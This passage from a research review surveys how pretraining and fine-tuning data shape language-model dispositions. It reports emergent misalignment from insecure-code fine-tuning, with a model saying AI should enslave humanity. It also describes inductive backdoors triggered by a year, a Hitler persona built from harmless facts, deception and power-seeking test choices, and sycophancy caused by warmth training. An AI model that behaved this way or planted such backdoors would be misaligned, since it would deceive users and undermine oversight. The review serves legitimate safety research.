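All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on over 250,000 preference pairs. With a "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the good-AI model 9%. Without the prompt, the good-AI model's rate was 13%, slightly higher than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the post-training safety examples, which were mostly about users seeking dangerous or toxic material, and the test, which was mostly about AIs deceiving people or seeking power.

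Surprisingly, the bad-AI model chose the misaligned action only 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. This may be because a model with a clear internal representation of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. But part of the drop may have come before post-training, since the bad-AI model's misalignment rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. The share of bad documents in its data stayed the same during those steps, and the team found no obvious error in the setup that would explain the fall. Timing also matters, since models that received the bad documents only late in training chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model.

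Adding good documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of base training, still gave 81% of the improvement that came from adding them throughout, measured with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. When the prompt contained only instructions for answering, midtraining gave only half the improvement, with rates of 35% for the unfiltered model, 24% with good documents in midtraining and 13% with good documents throughout. The extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic, did better than midtraining under both prompts and used a tenth as much synthetic data as adding good documents throughout.

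In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. They tested models on two-option moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. A model with 3 billion weights chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often if it had seen the reflections throughout pretraining than if it had seen them only in midtraining. With 1.7 billion weights and a fifth of the data, the gap was only about 4 points, so small experiments may understate the value of early data. The advantage on these dilemmas depended on post-training examples written in the same voice as the reflections. Midtraining alone was enough for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

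Values that a model learns from documents can also fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents promoting compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on compassionate question-and-answer pairs. The comparison is uneven, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they started from a model that had already been instruction-trained. If so, documents may have a more lasting effect on a model whose assistant character has not yet formed.

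*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's internal directions for the four character traits it studied form within the first 0.22% of pretraining and can still be used to steer the post-trained model. Post-training, mainly DPO, suppresses the traits' expression without erasing the directions.

### Do the answers reveal a disposition?

The evidence from *Alignment Pretraining* comes mostly from forced-choice questions, which can't show what a model would do unprompted. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice in midtraining to teach the models the format. To check that the intended answers were clear to a strong model, they gave the questions to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be harmless and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This check doesn't show that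 a small model's answers predict its behaviour in a long task, and they say their models are too weak for realistic tests of that kind.

The unfiltered model's 45% rate is also close to the 50% that random answers would give, so the model is better described as nearly indifferent than as inclined to misbehave. Of the four models, it had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position, and averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% score. If a model that would otherwise choose the misaligned action 31% of the time answered by position on a fifth of the questions, its measured rate would be 0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 35%. Position bias of that size would explain about 4 of the 14 percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered models.

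The more serious objection is that the team wrote the synthetic documents from the test questions, so a model that has seen thousands of documents about an AI designing an honest successor may simply have learned the answer. Tice and colleagues reply with the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents. The good-AI model's rate on these was 6%, against 40% for the unfiltered model, so it had not merely memorised scenarios. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover themes such as deception and power-seeking. The textbook results therefore support generalisation to new questions of a familiar kind, but do not show how the model would behave in a different kind of situation.

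Other results from the same project suggest that the effect is narrow. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much worse than adding the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this may be mainly because the targeted documents resemble the test. The good-AI documents also barely changed the base models' scores on the Big Five traits. When the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four developed emergent misalignment, and the good-AI model had no consistent advantage. The differences between the models did survive harmless further training, with misalignment rates about the same after 1.9 million conversations of coding and multiple-choice practice as at the end of post-training.

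The team had the resources for only one model size and one training run per condition, so its error bars reflect differences between prompts, not between runs. The random seed is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but it might explain a rise from 45% to 51%. Models developed without these synthetic documents can also reach similarly low rates. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action on 8% of the article questions and Olmo 3 7B on 13%. Both models are more capable than the experimental ones and differ from them in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Still, it raises the possibility that the added documents would help less with a stronger training pipeline.

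### Toxic text and control

Removing unwanted text from pretraining data has drawbacks that depend on what the developer does next. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models write less toxic text but left them worse at recognising it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether the knowledge that filtering removes could help developers control a model. They started from the theory that a network stores more features, such as "toxic" or "French", than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them must overlap. They measured the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

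$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 when a feature is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. If the "toxic" feature overlaps heavily with the "slang" feature, suppressing one will also suppress the other. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, rare features became less entangled as the network saw more examples of them.

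Li and colleagues pretrained one-billion-weight models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. With 10% of the data from 4chan, the base model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100 on ToxiGen, a test that uses prompts about minority groups. But the toxicity was easier to remove. With weak steering away from toxicity, this model scored 16 and the model trained only on clean data scored 36. After direct preference optimization, the scores were 27 and 39. After supervised fine-tuning, they were 38 and 39. Adding more 4chan data did not keep helping, and with steering the best results came at about 10%.

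The benefit looks smaller when the models are compared at steering strengths with similar side effects. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model reduced their ability to predict ordinary text by about the same amount. At those settings, the clean model scored 20 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model scored 8, where lower is better. On a second set of prompts, designed to draw out toxic completions, the clean model scored 13 and the 4chan model scored 14, so the 4chan model's advantage disappeared.

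The same text can therefore make a model's default behaviour worse and its later correction easier. Tice and colleagues suggest this explanation for their bad-AI model. But in their late-insertion experiments, bad documents that were added late did lasting harm, which is a reason not to rely on this effect. A developer who adds toxic data in the hope of training the behaviour away also creates a base model that is more toxic if used without the correction.

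### Subject matter and personality

Text unrelated to AI or abuse may also affect a model's manner. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested this with continued pretraining, which uses the ordinary pretraining objective on new text. They trained 11 variants of Llama-3-8B on about 69 million tokens each, from different combinations of sources such as legal opinions, classic literature, biomedical papers and programming forums. They then gave each variant a Big Five personality questionnaire with about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5.

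Openness ranged from 2.77 for the model trained on legal text to 3.27 for one trained on biomedical papers and Wikipedia, while the original model scored 3.13. Extraversion fell from 3.33 in the original model to between 2.91 and 3.16 in the variants. Wang and colleagues interpret these profiles as stable personalities that come from the language of the corpora and influence performance on reasoning tests.

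The scores are weak evidence for that. A model that picked uniformly at random from the five answers would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's neuroticism score was 3.14, with the same standard deviation, and most of the other scores are also near 3. If the items divide evenly among the traits, the largest shifts are still bigger than sampling error, so the new text probably changed something. But in most variants, extraversion fell closer to 3, so they may have been answering more randomly rather than becoming more reserved.

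The proposed causes are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues say that frequent commands in a corpus make a model more extraverted, yet the mathematical corpus had by far the most commands and produced an extraversion score of 2.99, below the original model's. They attribute this exception to the cooperative "we" of mathematical prose. With 11 corpora, five measures of language and five traits, it is easy to find such an explanation after seeing the results. Testing it would require new corpora that vary one feature at a time.

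### What developers disclose

Outsiders rarely have the information they need to connect a released model's habits to its pretraining data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. The average release met 8.9 criteria. Releases that also made training code and data substantially available averaged 16.1, while those that offered little beyond the weights averaged 5.2. A missed criterion means only that the documents gave too little detail, so the developer may still have carried out the step.

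The releases documented the contents of their corpora especially poorly. Only three met the criterion for breaking the data down by subject domain, and two met the criterion for language. None met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and test questions, which readers need to judge whether a good score reflects general behaviour or familiarity with the test.

Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve over time. In the audit, disclosure scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3 over its series. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and their proportions, but its later reports contain no equivalent list. The audit covers only models with public weights, so it excludes the leading closed models. Tice and colleagues could measure the effect of text about AI because they controlled the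 whole corpus. For most of the models in the audit, an outsider could not find out what share of the pretraining data was about AI.

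## Does it matter when in training the data arrives?

In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about badly behaved AIs did more lasting harm when they arrived late in training than when they appeared throughout. Timing can matter in three ways. The same data in a different order may produce a different model. The effects of early data may persist or fade with later training. And a network may gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Most experiments on these questions measured capability, such as test accuracy or how well a model predicts text. Only a few measured dispositions, and findings about capability may not apply to them.

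### Order and capability

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term primacy bias for the lasting harm that early data can do to later learning. Take a model with N weights and some target data, such as English text. One copy trains on the target first and another copy trains on something else first. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. The primacy bias is the gap in their loss ℓ on the target that remains after long training:

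$$\Delta(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta_{\text{other first}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta_{\text{target first}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

where θ(t) stands for the weights after t steps. Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, a model saw either English or one of four other corpora: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three-quarters of the steps used English and one-quarter used the other corpus. At all three sizes, the models that had started with another corpus predicted English worse at the end.

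This comparison changes the amount of English as well as its position. An English-first model gets English in 87.5% of its steps, and the others get it in 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng say each half was long enough for the loss to level off. If so, the extra English should have helped little. But their largest model trained on about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per weight, while a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight.

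Their experiments on small image classifiers are more convincing, because the second phase was four times as long as the first. Some networks spent the first phase learning random labels for the images. Narrow networks that did so still ended up worse at the true labels than networks that had not, even though they had forgotten most of the random ones. In wide networks, the gap almost disappeared. The narrow networks also reused more of the units that had been most active on the random labels, so they may have had less spare capacity for the new task.

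A cleaner test of order keeps every training sample and changes only the sequence. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) did this by training Pythia models, a family of small open language models, with 14 to 410 million weights on the same 300 billion tokens. The data was either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. In models of up to 160 million weights, the output layer deteriorated late in training when the data was shuffled, and sorting largely prevented this. At 410 million weights, the difference was almost gone. The smallest models went through the same sequence of learning phases under every ordering, and only the time they spent in each phase changed.

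Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of "wh-" question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the largest model. But sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri can't say whether difficulty caused these effects, because sorting by vocabulary also sorts by source. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put much of the programming material first.

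Ordering text from easy to hard seems to speed up learning. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights and found that the better curricula matched the accuracy of random ordering in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The advantage often narrowed by the end of training, but an easy-to-hard warm-up before random training gave lasting gains of up to 3.5%. These figures are the best results from many combinations of difficulty measure and schedule, so some of the gain may be luck.

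Some data helps only if it comes early. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on sequences of abstract symbols that describe a stack, a pile in which the last item added is the first one removed. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the model has to list what is left, A and C. The exercise used about 1% as many tokens as the language pretraining. The team inserted it at the start of pretraining, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, or at the end, and then fine-tuned each model on questions that require linking several facts.

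The exercise helped most when it came first, less when it came in the middle, and not at all on average when it came at the end. The largest gain was 3.9 points out of 100 on one set of questions, and the advantage lasted through 2.7 billion tokens of ordinary text. But the models with this early training were no better at predicting text, so a developer who checked only the pretraining loss would have missed the effect. The gains disappeared when the exercise required removing the oldest item instead of the newest.

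Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked which data moves a model's weights at each stage. They defined the contribution of a batch of examples B as the amount by which it shrinks the squared distance to the final weights θ*:

$$C(B) = \lVert\theta^* - \theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta^* - \theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

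If a single weight ends training at 10 and a batch moves it from 4 to 6, its squared distance from the final value falls from 36 to 16, so the batch's contribution is 20. Across 18 training runs of Pythia models, literary text contributed relatively more early in training, and text about science and technology contributed relatively more later. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Near the end, 8% to 10% of examples moved the weights away from their final values.

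This doesn't measure capability or disposition, because the final weights are where one run stopped, and a large change in the weights may barely affect behaviour. The estimates are also least reliable early in training. In the smallest model, their correlation with the exact values was 0.62 near the start and 0.95 late in training.

### Order and safety behaviour

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how timing affects one disposition, the tendency to go along with harmful requests. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Each model saw only safe text until the team introduced safety material, which they did at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a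 request, and harmful passages containing a special warning tag.

With ordinary sampling, the base models that started seeing the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After post-training, starting partway through was still best. After a further round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But with a decoding method that drops candidate responses when the model predicts that the warning tag will come next, the models that had seen the tags from the start of training were the safest.

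Starting earlier also means seeing more safety material. The 0% model saw it throughout all 600 billion tokens, and the 60% model only during the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity alone can't explain the results. They suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn from safety material, but they did not test this. Minder and colleagues, whose models read reflections on values, found a clear advantage on moral dilemmas when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining. The evidence on dispositions therefore does not point to a single best time.

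### Can later training undo an earlier effect?

Further training can quickly reverse what fine-tuning has taught a model. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour "elasticity". They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. They scored the text the models wrote, so the results are evidence about dispositions. The models given the most positive or safe examples started with the best scores and lost them fastest. After a steep drop the decline slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretraining state. The drop was steeper in larger models, and in versions of one model that had more pretraining.

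Their explanation relies on the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them all into one model of limited size. A small new dataset then disturbs the model's fit to the old ones. Ji and colleagues derive that the disturbance is inversely proportional to the size of each old dataset:

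$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{alignment}}}{\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}} \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{alignment}}|}$$

Here Δ is the change in the distance between the model's probabilities and those of a dataset, and |D| is the dataset's size. If pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and alignment used 1 billion, the distance to the alignment data should grow roughly 1,000 times as much as the distance to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more.

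The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, so it attributes the reversal to the size of the pretraining corpus, not to pretraining coming first. It also relies on an assumption about how responses are distributed, which Ji and colleagues call the main weakness of the theory. The experiments have a simpler weakness, which is that a model's score can drop further if it starts higher.

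In another test, they saved snapshots of models during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones. Training later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable each snapshot's outputs are, so this is weaker evidence than the scored responses.

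The content of the new data matters as well as its amount. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would predict do the most to bring back old behaviour.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that misbehaviour is elastic too. After they fine-tuned base models on misaligned responses, a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the bad behaviour. Their theory splits each change in the rate of aligned responses into a push from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current responses. In the simplest case, the rebound is

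$$R = -S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where S is the probability that the response will be aligned, a_i is the probability that token i comes next in an aligned response, and b_i is the same for a misaligned one. Suppose S is 0.9 and misaligned responses open with any of ten tokens, all equally likely, so the second sum is 0.1. If aligned responses always open with the same token, R is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they too open with any of ten equally likely tokens, R is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, and the pull away from alignment is about eleven times weaker.

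Varied safety data should therefore have a more lasting effect than repetitive data. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe replies, ranging from a single fixed template to a mixture of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started out equally safe but lost their safety faster under further training, even when the new data was ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The results agree with the theory, but the experiments did not measure the two forces directly.

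They also found that earlier training still affects a model after its behaviour has been reversed. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the score was back near its original level, and then repeated the first stage. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This happened with safe replies, positive and negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment. A pull towards pretraining can't explain this, because models with nearly the same score relearned at different speeds. A developer who trains away a bad behaviour and then checks only the model's responses could therefore miss how easily the behaviour would come back.

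### Losing the ability to learn

The idea that a network has a limited window for learning something comes from image recognition. Achille, Rovere and Soatto, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, borrowed the term "critical period" from animal development, where a lack of normal input early in life can permanently impair a skill. They trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, switched to sharp ones, and measured the final accuracy. If the switch came too late, the networks never became as accurate as those trained only on sharp pictures.

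The first version of *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks were most sensitive to blur around the 30th pass through the training images, while they were still learning rapidly. Blur that began later did little or no harm. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels caused no lasting damage, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. The damage therefore depends on the kind of defect in the early data as well as its severity. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023), which studies networks that combine several kinds of sensory input, attributes critical periods to complex, unstable changes early in training. All these experiments test capabilities rather than dispositions.

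Plasticity loss is a general decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, whereas a critical period affects one skill. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested for plasticity loss in GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million weights, excluding vocabulary embeddings. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle, and recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original.

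At first, experience with other languages usually helped the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower at learning it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The team fitted the onset with a power law:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times as many weights can train on only about 6.7 times as many tokens before it starts to decline. For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion, more than Olmo 3 used in pretraining.

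These last two figures extrapolate well beyond the largest model tested, and two of the eight models fit the curve poorly. The effect was also small, and differences between the training languages often hid it, so the team had to choose carefully when to test and then smooth the results. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite some support from a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent decline.

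Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages are not the only cause. The loss was slower in at least one case. A model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. The team looked for a cause inside the networks and found growing weights, inactive units, and attention heads (the parts that pick out relevant earlier tokens) that focused on almost everything or almost nothing, but none of these changes tracked the decline at every model size.

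Knowing Vietnamese is a capability, and the experiment did not test whether losing plasticity also makes it harder for a model to acquire new dispositions. Ji and colleagues found that more pretraining made fine-tuned behaviour easier to reverse. Declining plasticity might contribute to that, but their compression theory predicts the same result from the size of the corpus alone.

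## How far does narrow fine-tuning change behaviour outside its subject?

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples about one subject can change how it behaves on many others.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case is an experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, circulated in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In each of their dataset's 6,000 coding tasks, a user asks for help with Python code, and the assistant replies with code that contains an unrequested security hole, which it doesn't mention.

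The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on these tasks. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The team then asked both models open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original model 0%. In some answers, the fine-tuned model stated that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave harmful or violent advice. The 20% figure comes from eight questions the team selected. On a larger set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

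Two control datasets help to locate the cause. One had similar tasks with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for vulnerable code to use in a security class. Neither produced the broad effect on the standard questions, so insecure code alone isn't enough to cause it. The main dataset differs from the security-class one in that its code implies the assistant is sabotaging a user rather than helping a teacher.

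Later work qualified the security-class result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same dataset and added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. With those cues, the model gave misaligned answers at a significant rate. The harmless framing had confined the behaviour to prompts that resembled the training data.

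*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning on incorrect answers in many other subjects has the same broad effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, and that the effect also occurs in models that had never had safety training. A rate of 20% is well above the 4% to 6% that harmless datasets produced in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but smaller effects need more careful interpretation. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, reports apparent misalignment in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on real, benign datasets. Based on a manual reading of the responses, the post concludes that the usual scoring counted as misaligned several kinds of answer that did not show any broad change.

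### Harmless facts that add up to a character

Betley and colleagues later showed that narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour outside its subject even when the data contains nothing bad. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a recent invention.

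Another of their datasets consisted of 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each fact, such as a fondness for Wagner, is harmless and does not identify him on its own. After training on all 90, the model answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which tests models on material of the same kind, gives examples such as the speaker using the name "Wolf" on secret journeys and having a dog called Blondi. A filter that checks training examples one at a time for harmful content would pass nearly all of these facts.

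In an ordinary backdoor, the fine-tuning data pairs a trigger, such as a code word, with bad behaviour, and the model memorises the pair. Betley and colleagues also describe "inductive backdoors", in which the model infers a trigger and a behaviour that are both absent from the data. They fine-tuned a model on the goals of the protective Terminator in the second film. When a prompt placed the model in 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. An auditor searching the data for a suspicious trigger would find nothing, because the model learned the connection between the year and the villain in pretraining.

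These are striking cases that researchers built by hand, and they don't show how common such side effects are. Ye and colleagues count only six datasets in the weird-generalisation paper and a few dozen in the whole literature. Their automated search found 6,575 more, and a judge model rated many of them as natural as real post-training data. The search tuned the datasets on a single small model, but many also cause side effects in models of other families and sizes. However, to be included, a dataset needed only to measurably increase the behaviour and produce three responses that showed it. The search also looked for side effects deliberately, so its results don't show how often ordinary datasets have them.

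Developers have seen training data change a model's behaviour outside its subject in practice. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a business-skills dataset used in training Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Political and commercial data may carry similar risks. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes small datasets on economics, musical taste, finance and workplace policy that were factually defensible and passed content moderation. Models trained on them adopted the ideology the examples shared and applied it to subjects the data didn't cover, sometimes with extreme results.

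### Bad advice compared with a bad character

If a model can infer a character from scattered facts, then data that openly displays a character might change the model more than data that is only wrong. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 14 billion. The researchers collected 6,000 user questions in each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil, sycophantic or fact-inventing assistant. The comparison dataset, from earlier work, gave incorrect advice without displaying such a character.

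The models trained on evil answers scored much higher for misalignment than those trained on incorrect advice, which scored close to zero. Training on evil answers also left accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, intact, while training on incorrect advice lowered it in every group of subjects. Evil, sycophancy and the invention of facts all carried over to subjects outside the training data, though evil did so less strongly than the other two.

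The new character also made the models easier to misuse. Su and colleagues framed 100 malicious requests to suit the trained character. The original Llama model gave usable help with 1% of them, and the evil-trained version with 76%. For Qwen, the rate rose from 0% to 81%.

The judge's scoring criteria make the comparison between character and advice less fair than it seems. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts, so merely wrong answers did not count. The evil dataset taught the model to express the kind of malice the judge scored, and the incorrect advice did not. The near-zero score for bad advice also conflicts with the OpenAI study and other work in which bad medical or financial advice caused broad misalignment. The experiment shows that open malice spreads easily, but a test of character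 against content would need two datasets of equally harmful advice that differ only in tone.

### Training for warmth

Many developers train models to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a *Nature* study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot responses in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

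The tests used questions with checkable answers. Averaged over the models, the share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on a test of common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for model and task, the average increase was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ran from 4% to 35%, so the relative increase was large on the easier tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages.

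Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal details to the questions. When the user mentioned being sad, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap was 11 points, and when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion, it was 12.1 points. When the user showed deference by expressing admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

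Several checks support the view that warmth itself was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm responses were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points.
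- Fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style changed their error rates by between 3 points more and 13 points fewer.
- Asking the original models to be warm, through an instruction in the prompt, produced a similar but weaker and less consistent loss of accuracy.

The cold control is the most useful of these because it used the same conversations and the same kind of rewriting. However, Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o softened corrections or dropped caveats when it made responses warmer, the models may have learned some inaccuracy directly from the data. A cold rewrite would be less likely to introduce such changes. Either way, a developer who used the same method would get the same result, and the standard tests would show little sign of it.

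### What determines the size of the spread

How far narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour on other subjects depends partly on how well the model has learned the training subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment on other subjects generally grew as the loss on the training subject fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at the same training loss. The effect also varied by question, with average harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100.

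Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, put the same relationship into a formula. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, and then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. In a second set of runs they used sycophantic answers on legal or medical questions. If p_in is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and p_out the rate on another subject, then

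$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of subjects. If α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time on its training subject would do so 16% of the time on the other subject. At 84% on the training subject, the rate on the other subject would be 34%, and at 98% it would be about 59%.

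For most pairs of subjects, plotting the rate of a behaviour outside the training subject against the rate inside it put models from different families close to the same line. Changing the LoRA rank or penalising large weights moved models along the line but barely changed its slope, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by making models learn the behaviour less strongly in the first place. Training only the last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice. For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal whichever layers were trained, so a model that learned to flatter on legal questions flattered about as much on financial ones.

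When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's behaviour from the others, the typical prediction explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. All the subjects were requests for advice, so they were similar in form.

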